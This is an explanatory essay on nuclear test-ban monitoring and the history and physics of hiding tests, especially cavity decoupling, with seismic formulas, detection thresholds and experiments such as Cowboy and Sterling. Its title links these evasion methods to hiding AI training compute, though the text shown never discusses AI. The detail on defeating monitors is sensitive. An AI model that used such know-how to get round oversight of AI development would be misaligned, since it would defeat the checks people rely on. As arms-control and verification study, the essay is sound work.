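# Ways to hide a nuclear test from test-ban monitoring, and what they suggest about hiding AI training compute

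## Nuclear test bans and the signals an explosion gives off

A nuclear test is an explosion set off to try out a new weapon design, check that an old one still works, or show other states what a state can do. States have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and the United States conducted more than half of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Test-ban treaties forbid some or all such explosions, and test-ban monitoring is the effort to detect violations, usually from a great distance. Since 1959 analysts have tried to anticipate cheating by writing evasion scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how a party to a treaty might break it without getting caught. Judging a scenario takes some knowledge of what the treaties forbid, what signals an explosion sends through the ground, and how small an explosion the monitors can detect.

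### What the treaties forbid

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground. Testing then moved underground, and every known test since China's last atmospheric explosion in 1980 has taken place there. Monitoring therefore relies mainly on seismology, the study of waves in the solid Earth.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, banned underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases, given as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount.) Explosions near that limit have a seismic magnitude of about 6.1. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) explains that detecting them was little trouble and that the main difficulty was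 estimating their yield.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, changed the task by forbidding "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", of any size, anywhere. It is not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so, although 188 states have signed and Tonga became the 179th to ratify in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026). The CTBTO is the treaty's organisation in Vienna and is still a preparatory body. The United States and China have never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has kept to a declared moratorium since 1998. Those moratoria now look less secure, because in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer,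 *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

People often call the CTBT a "zero-yield" treaty, though the zero-yield standard permits some fission. During the negotiations, some states wanted to forbid every explosive experiment in which any fission happens. American negotiators pointed out that even an inert lump of fissile material has a fission yield slightly above zero, and proposed forbidding self-sustaining chain reactions instead. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses this standard in terms of the number of neutrons N in the material, which changes at the rate dN/dt = αN. If α stays below zero throughout the experiment, each chain of fissions dies out and the experiment is "subcritical", which the standard permits. It forbids any experiment in which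 α rises above zero, even briefly, because the chain reaction then sustains itself.

The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all read the CTBT this way, according to the Arms Control Association, but no agreed text sets out this reading. The reading also puts the legal limit far below what a distant instrument could detect. A forbidden experiment might release the energy of one kilogram of TNT inside a steel vessel. The lowest commonly cited worldwide detection threshold for the treaty's monitoring network is 100 tonnes, a hundred thousand times more.

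### Waves from an explosion and from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions. The fastest resulting wave is the P wave (for "primary"), in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel. S waves ("secondary") shake the ground at right angles to the direction of travel and move at about 60 percent of the speed of P waves, so they arrive later. Seismologists call P and S waves body waves because they pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel along the outside of the Earth, rather like ripples on a pond.

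Earthquakes and explosions produce these waves in different proportions. In an earthquake, two bodies of rock slip past each other, and this shearing generates strong S waves and surface waves. An explosion mostly compresses the surrounding rock, which puts relatively more of its energy into P waves. Most methods for telling the two apart measure this difference.

Body waves lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from the source, so stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor the whole country. Monitoring relied mostly on these "teleseismic" signals until the 1990s. For explosions well below a kiloton, they may be enough to detect an event but not to identify it. "Regional" signals, recorded within about 1,600 kilometres, preserve the high frequencies that small explosions produce. They also pass through the crust and upper mantle, the most complicated part of the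 Earth, so analysts have to calibrate each region before they can interpret the signals properly. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that regional data improved sensitivity by as much as a factor of ten in many continental areas.

### Detection, location and identification

Detection means noticing that an event occurred. At each station, software compares the average ground motion over a short recent window with the average over a longer one, and logs an arrival when the ratio passes a set level. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes this detector as both robust and weak because it assumes nothing about the signal's shape. Many stations are arrays, groups of seismometers whose records a computer can add together. Adding the records strengthens the signal and partly cancels the noise,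 which improves sensitivity by up to the square root of the number of instruments, or fourfold for an array of 16.

One arrival at one station is of little use. A good station may log hundreds in a day, and analysts have to work out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event. They then search for the latitude, longitude, depth and starting time that best fit the arrival times. The result is an area, usually an ellipse, because the timing and the models of how fast waves travel through different rocks are imperfect. Once the treaty is in force, inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 kilometres in radius, so a location much vaguer than that would leave them searching in the wrong place.

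Identification means showing what kind of event occurred. Seismologists do this using discriminants, which are measured features that distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The simplest is depth. Nobody drills ten kilometres down to test a weapon, so an event that is definitely deeper than that is almost certainly an earthquake. But depth is hard to determine without nearby stations or clear reflections from the surface.

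Another discriminant compares two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude, mb, measures an event's size from its P waves on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold change in amplitude. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, does the same with surface waves. A shallow earthquake has a larger Ms than an explosion of equal mb. The comparison works well for large events but poorly for small ones, whose surface waves are lost in the background noise. It can also be unreliable at moderate sizes. North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests came close to passing as earthquakes under the Ms:mb rule the CTBTO then used to screen events, and the organisation adopted a new rule in 2010.

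Analysts now distinguish small explosions from small earthquakes mainly by the ratio of P to S waves at high frequency. The National Research Council credits such regional discriminants with a roughly tenfold improvement in telling the two apart, and gives examples for explosions of only a few tonnes. The method works less well in tectonically active regions such as the Middle East, where the rock absorbs S waves more than P waves. An earthquake there can lose the S waves that would identify it, so analysts need a larger event to be sure.

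None of this shows that an explosion was nuclear. Ringdal (1989) wrote that no seismic method could reliably distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one of similar yield. In 2012, the National Research Council still thought that conclusively proving a low-yield explosion was nuclear would probably take radioactive debris or an on-site inspection, in which treaty inspectors search the suspect area.

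### From magnitude to yield

To turn a magnitude into a yield, seismologists use a formula fitted to past tests. The standard one for hard rock is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

with Y in kilotons. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, trace it to work by Ringdal and colleagues in 1992 on the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. It applies to coupled explosions, those in close contact with the surrounding rock, and it fits tests above about one kiloton. For 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero and the formula gives mb 4.45. For 100 tonnes, or 0.1 kilotons, the logarithm is −1 and the result is 3.70. At the other end, 150 kilotons gives 6.08, which agrees with the magnitude of 6.1 for the largest tests that the 1974 treaty allowed.

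The 100-tonne figure is doubtful because it extends the formula beyond its data, and the formula's slope reflects how deep past testers buried their devices. At constant depth, a tenfold increase in yield would produce a tenfold increase in amplitude, a slope of 1.0. But testers buried larger devices deeper to keep the debris in, and greater depth reduces the amplitude for a given yield, so the slope is 0.75 (a 5.6-fold increase). A state testing a very small device would be unlikely to bury it as shallowly as this pattern implies. The National Research Council therefore uses a slope of 1.0 below mb 4, which gives a lower magnitude for a given small yield and a larger yield for a given magnitude.

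The constant also varies by region. Rock under the Nevada test site absorbs P waves more strongly than the old, cold rock of Kazakhstan, so the council lowers the constant from 4.45 to 4.05 for Nevada. It uses 4.30 for Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site.

| Yield of a coupled explosion | mb, Semipalatinsk constant, slope 0.75 | mb, same constant, slope 1.0 | mb, Nevada constant, slope 0.75 | mb, same constant, slope 1.0 |
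|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 500 tonnes | 4.22 | 4.15 | 3.82 | 3.75 |
| 100 tonnes | 3.70 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 3.05 |

The choice of constant and slope greatly affects the estimated yield. An event of mb 3.4 is estimated at about 40 tonnes with the Semipalatinsk constant and a slope of 0.75, 90 tonnes with the same constant and a slope of 1.0, and 220 tonnes with the Nevada constant and a slope of 1.0. The full range may be wider still. The upper limit that Khalturin and colleagues drew over their data on chemical and nuclear shots in hard rock allows a 100-tonne explosion to reach mb 3.9. The smallest of their 26 nuclear explosions was 230 tonnes, so they relied on chemical blasts for lower yields. *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) derives a new relation from Soviet explosions for civil purposes, allowing for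 errors in both the announced yields and the magnitudes.

Small seismic events are also common. About 21 a day worldwide exceed mb 4.0, and lowering that threshold by one unit of magnitude raises the number roughly tenfold. At that rate, roughly 40 to 75 events a day are at least as large as a coupled 100-tonne test in good rock.

### The International Monitoring System and its neighbours

The treaty's own network is the International Monitoring System (IMS), with 321 stations and 16 laboratories planned in 89 countries. It is already operating, although the treaty has not entered into force. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations at the end of 2025. Officials usually quote a total of 307 facilities, which includes the 14 certified laboratories.

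| Technology | What it records | Stations planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | Waves in the ground, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Seismic, auxiliary | The same, used to refine events already found | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

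Eleven stations are enough to monitor the oceans because a layer of deep water carries sound very well. In most of the open sea, the IMS can detect an explosion of less than a tonne. Infrasound stations listen for explosions in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations are slow because the wind has to carry radioactive material to them, but only they can provide direct evidence that an explosion was nuclear.

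All the data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which publishes bulletins of events and marks those that look like earthquakes. The treaty leaves the final judgement about whether a state has carried out a nuclear test to the member states, not the Centre.

States also monitor for nuclear tests with their own instruments. The largest national system is run by the US Air Force Technical Applications Center. It has seismic stations, aircraft that fly into a suspected plume to collect particles and xenon gas, and satellite sensors that watch for the flash, radio pulse and radiation of an explosion in the air or in space. The International Monitoring System (IMS) has no satellites. The American system can concentrate on countries that worry the US government, whereas the IMS has to cover the globe evenly. But because the American system is secret, other governments have to take much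 of its evidence on trust. Thousands of civilian earthquake stations belong to neither system, and anyone can use the data from many of them.

### What 500 tonnes and 100 tonnes mean

Officials and scientists give different figures for the smallest test the IMS can catch. On 6 February 2026, Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, said the system was capable of "detecting" tests of about 500 tonnes or more (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February he used the same figure for "identifying events consistent with nuclear test explosions" (CTBTO, 2026). The later wording must be the more accurate one, because the same statement reports that the IMS had detected two events in China in June 2020 that were far below 500 tonnes, but could not assess their cause. The VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, also explains 500 tonnes as the level for assessing a cause with confidence. So Floyd's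 figure is a cautious one for the whole world. In April he told reporters that the organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes (Rudaw).

The figure of 100 tonnes covers only detection. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues give it as a worldwide threshold, with lower ones in some regions, which is somewhat optimistic. The National Research Council defined its threshold as the magnitude at which an event has a 90 percent chance of being detected by at least three primary stations, the minimum needed to locate it. For Asia, Europe and North Africa, this was mb 3.4, or 90 tonnes in rock that carries waves well and 220 tonnes in rock that does not. For the entire world, it was mb 3.8, or 220 and 560 tonnes respectively. So 100 tonnes is reasonable for most of Russia, all of North Korea and large parts of China, but not for Iran or the floor of the southern oceans. These numbers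 date from 2007, when 38 primary stations were sending data, and the council expected the full network to lower the threshold in Asia by 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units.

In practice, monitoring may be less sensitive than calculated. Kitov plotted more than 5,000 events that the data centre had listed since 2003 in a wide area around Lop Nor, China's test site, and found the list complete only down to about mb 4.0. With the Semipalatinsk constant, that corresponds to 250 to 350 tonnes. He read this level off a graph, and it reflects what analysts listed rather than what the stations could have recorded. Still, it suggests that some events above the 100-tonne level never reach the bulletin.

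National systems can detect smaller explosions. The council estimated that the United States could detect explosions down to about 20 tonnes in countries of concern, and thought that instruments placed at a test site by agreement could detect them down to 5 tonnes. All these figures are for coupled explosions that the tester does not try to hide.

### Four ways to hide

A tester can try to evade monitoring at different stages. One way is to weaken the signal at its source so that too few stations detect it. The classic method is to fire the device in a large underground cavity. Another way is to time the test to coincide with a large earthquake nearby, so that analysts don't separate the explosion's waves from the earthquake's stronger ones. A tester can also make the explosion look like something innocent, such as a blast at a working mine, so that monitors detect it but misidentify it.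 The remaining option is to test far out in space or over a remote ocean, where instruments are sparse or a detection would not show who was responsible.

A real plan can combine these methods. A mine blast can mask a nuclear signal and also provide an innocent explanation for any part that is still detected. Any underground test also has to keep radioactive gas from escaping, which hiding the seismic signal doesn't do. An American academy panel reviewed the proposals in 2002 and found only two plausible: testing in a cavity and masking the test with a mine blast. It expected either method to carry a significant risk of detection except at very low yields.

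## Why an explosion in a large cavity shakes the ground less

Hiding a test in a large underground cavity is called cavity decoupling. The decoupling factor is the low-frequency seismic amplitude of a coupled explosion divided by that of an equal explosion in a cavity, so a factor of 70 means that the ground at a distant station moves one seventieth as far. The idea of decoupling came out of a dispute in the United States over whether to ban tests at all. Physicists on both sides accepted the theory almost at once, then argued about how well it would work in real rock.

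### The "big hole" theory

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts and designed a network of control posts to police a test ban. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who favoured a ban, had already looked into whether a tester could defeat such a network by setting off the bomb in a large underground chamber. In *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, Brown and Bethe thought a chamber might make a 5-kiloton explosion look like half a kiloton, and suggested digging it in a salt dome. But according to Jacobson and Stein's history, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Bethe argued at the conference that a cavity could not muffle the signal.

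Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, opposed a ban and doubted that any network could enforce one. After the conference he asked physicists at Livermore and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, to think of ways to cheat. Their early ideas, which included firing the device in a porous or expanding container, seemed impractical. Albert Latter of RAND then returned to the cavity and worked through the theory. He found that Bethe's calculations were correct but did not apply to a cavity so large that the rock around it stayed elastic, meaning that it sprang back to its original shape. A cavity that large would reduce the signal by a factor of several hundred.

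Teller found this so convincing that he dropped the other schemes. In January 1959, his side presented only Latter's scheme to the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members, including Bethe, immediately accepted it in general terms. Latter and his colleagues LeLevier, Martinelli and McMillan set out the theory in RAND report R-348, *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, on 30 March 1959. The government withheld the report from the public until 22 December, partly because it feared teaching the Soviet Union how to evade the network.

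A panel under Lloyd Berkner, which was already studying how to improve seismic detection, examined the theory on 5 and 6 March 1959. Latter told the panel that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, and Bethe put the factor at 700. The panel's published finding gave only "a factor of ten or more". Jacobson and Stein call this understatement grossly misleading, though they suggest that the panel was being cautious about an untested theory. The panel had evidence for the lower figure, because an American test called Evans had produced a signal ten times weaker than that of another test with about the same yield, even though nobody had tried to muffle the Evans explosion. The version of the finding that Berkner sent to the president's science adviser, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, added that theory allowed a much greater reduction.

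Once the Americans knew of the theory, they had to decide whether to tell the Soviets. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, Killian urged his successor as science adviser to disclose the "Latter Hole" completely and to propose nuclear experiments to test it. Bethe and Latter presented the theory to American, British and Soviet experts in Geneva on 2 December 1959. In *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe*, Panofsky (2005) recalls that the delegation chose Bethe because the Soviet scientists knew he wanted a ban and would not suspect him of wrecking the talks. Bethe later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed" because the presentation implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale.

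The Soviet scientists seemed stunned. Their leader, Yevgeny Fedorov, sourly compared the theory to a book that Latter had written with Teller. The Soviet scientists tried to rebut the theory, then conceded that the calculations were valid but objected that nobody had shown the method would work in practice. The objection was fair at the time, because the only experiments anyone could cite were small British ones with TNT. The first shot of the American Cowboy series came on 17 December, the day before the meeting ended.

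### What a coupled explosion does to rock

The best-studied underground explosion at that time was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test the United States fired in September 1957 in Nevada tuff, a soft rock made of volcanic ash. According to Brown and Bethe, later drilling showed that the explosion had opened a hole with a radius of 17 metres, which soon collapsed. A shell of once-molten rock held the solid radioactive debris, and crushed rock extended out to about 40 metres. Roughly 1 percent of the explosion's energy had gone into seismic waves.

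The shock wave weakens as it travels outward through the broken rock. At some distance, called the elastic radius, the pressure drops low enough for the rock to spring back instead of breaking. Seismic waves start from this boundary, so a distant station records the push on a sphere much larger than the bomb. Murphy and Barker (1995), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Seismic Characteristics*, give the strength of the low-frequency signal as proportional to

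P × r³

where r is the elastic radius and P is the pressure there. For a given rock at a given depth, P is roughly constant, and the signal depends on how far the damage spreads. Halving the elastic radius would cut the signal eightfold.

A large cavity reduces the elastic radius by surrounding the explosion with gas instead of rock. A strong shock weakens with about the cube of distance in air, but only with about the square of distance in rock, so it can become too weak to damage rock after travelling a shorter distance through air. If the cavity wall lies beyond that distance, no rock breaks and the wall becomes the elastic boundary. Most of the energy stays in the cavity as heat.

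### Why a still larger hole gains nothing

The size of the signal follows from the pressure of the hot gas and the stiffness of the rock. Once the shocks inside the chamber have died down, the explosion's energy W fills a volume V with gas at a pressure

p = (γ − 1)W/V

The pressure that a given amount of heat produces depends on γ (gamma), a property of the gas. Berkner's panel calculated that a 1-kiloton explosion in a cavity of 150,000 cubic metres would produce 50 atmospheres, which implies that γ − 1 is about 0.18.

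Suppose that the chamber is a sphere of radius a, and that the surrounding rock has rigidity μ (mu), its resistance to a change of shape. In elastic rock, the gas pushes the wall outward by pa/4μ. Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960), in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, use the same expression, with the weight of the overlying rock in place of the gas pressure, for how far an empty cavity shrinks. Farther out, the displaced volume spreads over larger and larger spheres, so the displacement u falls with the square of the distance r from the centre:

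u = pa³/(4μr²)

The quantity pa³/4μ is the strength of the source for long-period (low-frequency) waves. A sphere has the volume V = 4πa³/3, so a³ equals 3V/4π. The gas equation also says that pV equals (γ − 1)W. Putting these into the expression gives

source strength = pa³/4μ = 3pV/(16πμ) = 3(γ − 1)W/(16πμ)

Once a cavity is large enough to keep the surrounding rock elastic, making it larger doesn't weaken the low-frequency signal any further. Doubling the volume halves the pressure, but the lower pressure acts on a larger wall, and the two changes cancel exactly. The signal's strength is still proportional to the yield, so a cavity weakens the signal from a large explosion without removing it. Stiffer rock also gives a weaker signal.

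Berkner's panel reached the same result by calculating the energy in the waves. The panel noted that the signal does not depend on the radius of the hole "once the hole is big enough", and that amplitude is proportional to yield. It assumed hard rock with a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre and a wave speed of 5 kilometres per second. If its elastic properties are otherwise typical, such rock has a rigidity of about 170 kilobars, and the formula gives a source strength of 2.7 cubic metres for 1 kiloton. For Rainier, the panel used a measured displacement of 15 centimetres at 110 metres. Multiplying this by the square of the distance gives a source strength of 1,800 cubic metres, or about 1,070 per kiloton.

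The ratio is about 400, between Latter's 300 and the panel's 700. We should not expect an exact match, because this comparison of displacements leaves out the density and wave speed of each rock, which also affect wave energy.

The panel acknowledged that it had not worked out the surface waves and was "entirely ignorant" about how often rock contains cracks. It also found it paradoxical that the predicted signal was about 30 times weaker than the earth shock observed from open-air explosions of equal yield. One likely reason is that the shock from an air burst sweeps across the ground at about the speed of seismic surface waves and so can build them up as it goes, which does not happen with an explosion in a buried chamber.

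### One kiloton in salt

For a cavity in salt about 1 kilometre down, the RAND group specified 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton, which for 1 kiloton is a sphere about 51 metres across. With γ − 1 at 0.18, a 1-kiloton explosion would raise the gas inside to about 108 bars (108 times normal air pressure). The overlying rock exerts about 200 bars at that depth, so the gas would push outward about half as hard as the rock presses inward. Because salt has a rigidity of about 100 kilobars, the wall would move only 7 millimetres.

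The comparison with the overlying weight matters because rock withstands squeezing much better than stretching. The weight of the rock around an empty spherical cavity squeezes the wall along its surface at 1.5 times the overburden pressure (the pressure from the rock above). Gas at pressure p reduces this squeeze by p/2, so uncracked rock goes into tension, and may crack, when p exceeds three times the overburden pressure. If the rock already has cracks, gas can force them open once p exceeds the overburden pressure.

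RAND's limit of half the overburden is stricter than either of these because the shock wave bounces off the wall just after the explosion, producing a pressure spike much higher than the steady pressure that follows. Latter and his colleagues chose the volume so that even this spike would not make the salt flow. They thought a tester could perhaps use a smaller cavity by suppressing the spike. Berkner's panel described one suggestion for doing this, which was to fill the chamber with hydrogen or thin air so that radiation would carry the energy to the wall before a strong gas shock could form.

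The later nuclear experiment Sterling, in Mississippi salt, gave a measured decoupling factor of about 70. The logarithm of 70 is 1.85, so a cavity that good lowers the magnitude by 1.85 units. Murphy and Barker subtract this from the standard hard-rock formula:

| Yield | Coupled, mb | In a cavity with a factor of 70, mb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 2.60 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 3.35 |

At a fixed depth, seismic amplitude is roughly proportional to yield, so a decoupled 1-kiloton test produces about the same signal as a coupled nuclear explosion of about 14 tonnes. A decoupled 10-kiloton test falls just below mb 3.4, the National Research Council's detection threshold for Asia, Europe and North Africa, and a decoupled 1-kiloton test falls well below it. Even if a denser network recorded the 1-kiloton test, analysts would have to pick it out from some 500 natural events a day worldwide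 that are at least as large. That figure assumes that the number of natural events keeps rising at the usual rate down to that magnitude.

### The factor of 300 and its reference rock

A decoupling factor compares an explosion in a cavity with a coupled explosion, which may be in a different rock. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) gives a factor of 300 for a cavity in salt or hard rock compared with a coupled explosion in Nevada tuff. It used tuff as the reference because the experts in Geneva had calculated their network's performance from Rainier, a test in tuff. The Cowboy experiments, which used conventional explosives, compared salt with salt and found a factor of about 120. Latter concluded that the two figures were consistent because a coupled explosion in salt gave a signal two or three times weaker than one in tuff.

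That conclusion does not hold as a general rule. Murphy and Barker, who had decades more data, class dry Nevada tuff among the rocks that transmit an explosion's energy poorly, with magnitudes 0.75 units below those in hard rock. The factor of 300 does not use hard rock as its baseline, so subtracting its logarithm, 2.48, from the hard-rock formula would be a mistake.

The factor of 70 is safer to use because the coupled and decoupled explosions took place in the same salt. It may still be too low for an ideal cavity. Murphy and Barker report evidence that Sterling was not fully decoupled. They also report that computer models that reproduce Sterling's result predict factors of 100 to 200 for considerably larger cavities. These higher factors are consistent with the rule that extra volume gains nothing, which applies only once the wall is fully elastic.

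### Partial decoupling

A tester who cannot dig a large enough cavity might use a smaller one and accept some damage to the wall. Latter reported that decoupling weakened only gradually once the rock broke, whereas physicists before Cowboy had guessed that it would disappear. He inferred from this that a tester could fire 20 kilotons in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 and still escape detection by the Geneva network.

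The gradual loss makes sense if the damaged zone grows gradually. Latter, Martinelli and colleagues expressed the loss as an "undecoupling factor" U, the number of times stronger the signal becomes than it would be if the wall had stayed elastic:

U = (Δp/p) × (r/a)³

Here p is the steady gas pressure, a is the cavity's radius, r is the radius beyond which the rock stays elastic, and Δp is the rise in pressure at that radius. In a fully elastic cavity, r equals a and Δp equals p, so U is 1. If the wall breaks, r grows, and because U depends on the cube of r, even a fairly thin damaged zone matters. Pressure falls off with distance more slowly in cracked rock than in intact rock, which increases r further. In the most overloaded Cowboy shot, with gas at five times the overburden pressure, U was about 10.

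Those shots took place only about 250 metres down, where the overburden is 50 bars, so five times the overburden barely exceeded the strength of the salt. At 1 kilometre, five times the overburden would be 1,000 bars, and the salt would flow as well as crack. According to the plasticity study, U at 1,000 bars would be about 3 for salt that hardens strongly as it deforms, 8 for salt that hardens weakly and 110 for salt that does not harden. A U of 110 would remove nearly all the benefit of the cavity.

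Laboratory data suggested that salt hardens, and the RAND group expected a deep, overloaded cavity to do at least as well as Cowboy. But nobody had measured salt under the right conditions, so the group asked for new experiments. Latter's 20-kiloton example falls in this uncertain range, because under the half-overburden rule, a 20-kiloton explosion in a cavity sized for 2 kilotons produces five times the overburden pressure. The gradual loss is therefore well supported for modest overloading, but much less so for the heavy overloading that would save a tester most of the digging.

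### Why the factor shrinks at high frequencies

The derivation above treats the gas pressure as a steady push, which is accurate only for low-frequency waves. *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions* (Latter, Martinelli and Teller, 1959) assumed that the rock transmits only low frequencies to distant stations. Stations close to the explosion also receive higher frequencies, so a cavity hides the test from them less effectively.

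Every explosion has a corner frequency, above which its signal weakens rapidly. Larger sources have lower corner frequencies. A coupled explosion has a large elastic radius, so its corner frequency is low. The panel put it at about 4 hertz (cycles per second) for the Rainier test. For a cavity of 33 metres in the panel's hard rock, it is about 24 hertz. Between 4 and 24 hertz, the coupled signal weakens as frequency rises but the decoupled signal does not, so the difference in their strength shrinks.

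Murphy and Barker approximate the narrowing by assuming that the decoupling factor falls with the square of frequency between the two corner frequencies, then levels off. Frequency rises sixfold from 4 to 24 hertz, so the factor would fall 36-fold, from 70 at low frequency to about 2. Berkner's panel had noticed the effect in 1959 but thought it milder. It estimated that the factor for a 1-kiloton explosion would fall from 700 to about 350 at frequencies near 10 hertz, which stations 170 kilometres apart could record.

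Seismic records from real tests support the general pattern. *Studies in decoupling* compares Sterling with Salmon, the larger coupled test that created Sterling's cavity, at distances of 16 to 32 kilometres. The cavity reduced both P waves and Lg, a crustal wave made up largely of S-wave energy, less at high frequencies than at low ones. At high frequencies it also reduced P waves less than Lg, which should help monitors because a higher ratio of P to S energy makes the event look more like an explosion.

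The square rule also works well in the one direct test that Murphy and Barker describe. They applied the rule in reverse to Sterling's record at 16 kilometres and obtained a close match to Salmon's record at the same station. But they warn against applying it to other frequencies or cavity sizes. In their computer simulation, the first pressure spike deforms the wall and the shock then echoes around the chamber, which adds high-frequency energy that the rule leaves out.

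### The case for high-frequency monitoring

If a cavity hides low frequencies best, monitors could listen at high ones. In *An evaluation of seismic decoupling and underground nuclear test monitoring*, Evernden, Archambeau and Cranswick (1986) argued for using energy at around 30 hertz to detect low-yield explosions and tell them from earthquakes. At a quiet site, the ground's natural background motion is very weak at such frequencies, so even a faint signal might stand out.

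The identification method relied partly on a model in which an earthquake's signal falls with the cube of frequency above the corner frequency, while an explosion's falls only with the square. Between 10 and 30 hertz, the earthquake's signal would then weaken 27-fold and the explosion's 9-fold, so an explosion that matched the earthquake at 10 hertz would be three times as strong at 30. But seismologists also had a rival model in which earthquake signals fall with the square of frequency too. If that model is right, the rate of decline doesn't distinguish earthquakes from explosions, and the method loses much of its power to identify what it detects.

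A second dispute concerned how far such fast vibrations travel. Rock absorbs energy on every cycle, and the amplitude that survives a journey of t seconds at frequency f is

e^(−πft/Q)

where Q measures how little energy the rock absorbs. Take a journey of 100 seconds, roughly 800 kilometres for a P wave, through rock with a Q of 1,000. At 3 hertz, 39 percent of the amplitude survives. At 30 hertz, less than one part in 10,000 does. If Q is ten times higher at 30 hertz than at 3, however, the surviving share is the same at both frequencies. Measurements in southern Norway showed that Q does rise strongly with frequency in the old, stable rock there, which favoured the proposal. Nobody could assume the same of a tectonically active region.

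Results from recording stations were less encouraging for high-frequency monitoring. NORESS, an array in Norway built to study small events, picked up distant Eurasian explosions at frequencies up to about 10 hertz, but a single sensor usually recorded them most clearly between 2 and 4 hertz. On the high-frequency channel at another research station, more than half of the recorded events were visible only after analysts filtered out everything above 4 hertz. These results do not rule out 30-hertz monitoring at short range, where a cavity's advantage is smallest, but they suggest that it would need many quiet stations inside the suspected country, and therefore that country's consent.

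## Experiments that measured cavity decoupling

An experimenter can measure a decoupling factor directly by firing equal charges with and without a cavity in the same rock and recording both with the same instruments. Chemical experiments have usually met these conditions, but with charges hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a kiloton. The nuclear evidence comes mainly from two explosions in cavities, an American one in 1966 and a Soviet one in 1976. Neither was paired with a nuclear explosion of equal yield without a cavity, and both were too powerful for their cavities to decouple them fully.

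### Cowboy: chemical charges in salt

The Cowboy experiments of 1959–60 took place in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana, in two spherical cavities about 245 metres down. The cavities were 12 and 30 feet across (3.7 and 9.1 metres). The team fired conventional charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds (9 to 907 kilograms) in the cavities and, for comparison, charges of equal size packed tightly into the salt. Instruments at the surface recorded the shots as far as 100 kilometres away.

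Latter's decoupling factor of 120 came from charges small enough that the cavity wall deformed only elastically. Murphy, Kitov and colleagues (1996) estimated a factor of about 70 for the same series in *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities*. Part of the difference may come from the choice of frequencies, because the factor falls as frequency rises.

Overfilling the smaller cavity provided evidence that decoupling fades gradually. A 1,000-pound charge produced pressures about 15 times the wall's elastic limit, yet the decoupling factor fell only to about 30. The damage was so slight that the team reused the cavity for a 2,000-pound charge, and the factor was still about 15. Latter concluded that a tester who accepted this weaker effect could make the cavity about 30 times smaller than the elastic rule required.

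He also expected a nuclear device to do at least as well, because its first pressure spike is short compared with the time the cavity takes to vibrate once, whereas a conventional explosive pushes on the wall for longer. Only a nuclear test could show whether this advantage outweighed the tendency of salt to flow at greater depth.

### Salmon and Sterling

In 1964 the United States fired Salmon, a coupled nuclear explosion of 5.3 kilotons, 828 metres down in a Mississippi salt dome. The explosion left a standing cavity, nearly spherical except for rubble and once-molten salt on the floor. In December 1966 a second device, Sterling, exploded in this cavity with a yield of 0.38 kilotons.

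Nobody fired a coupled 0.38-kiloton explosion at the site, so seismologists estimated the signal it would have produced by scaling down the records of Salmon, which was 14 times more powerful. Comparing Sterling's signal with that estimate gives the factor of about 70. If amplitude is proportional to yield, Salmon's low-frequency waves were about 1,000 times larger than Sterling's, or 14 times from the yield multiplied by 70 from the cavity.

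The factor of 70 has held up well. The Russian seismologists Adushkin, Kitov and Sultanov also used it in *Experimental Results of USSR Nuclear Explosion Decoupling Measurements* (1992), and they had a Soviet nuclear test to compare it with. It makes Sterling equivalent to a coupled explosion of only about 5 tonnes, which fits their observation that no station beyond 240 kilometres recorded the test.

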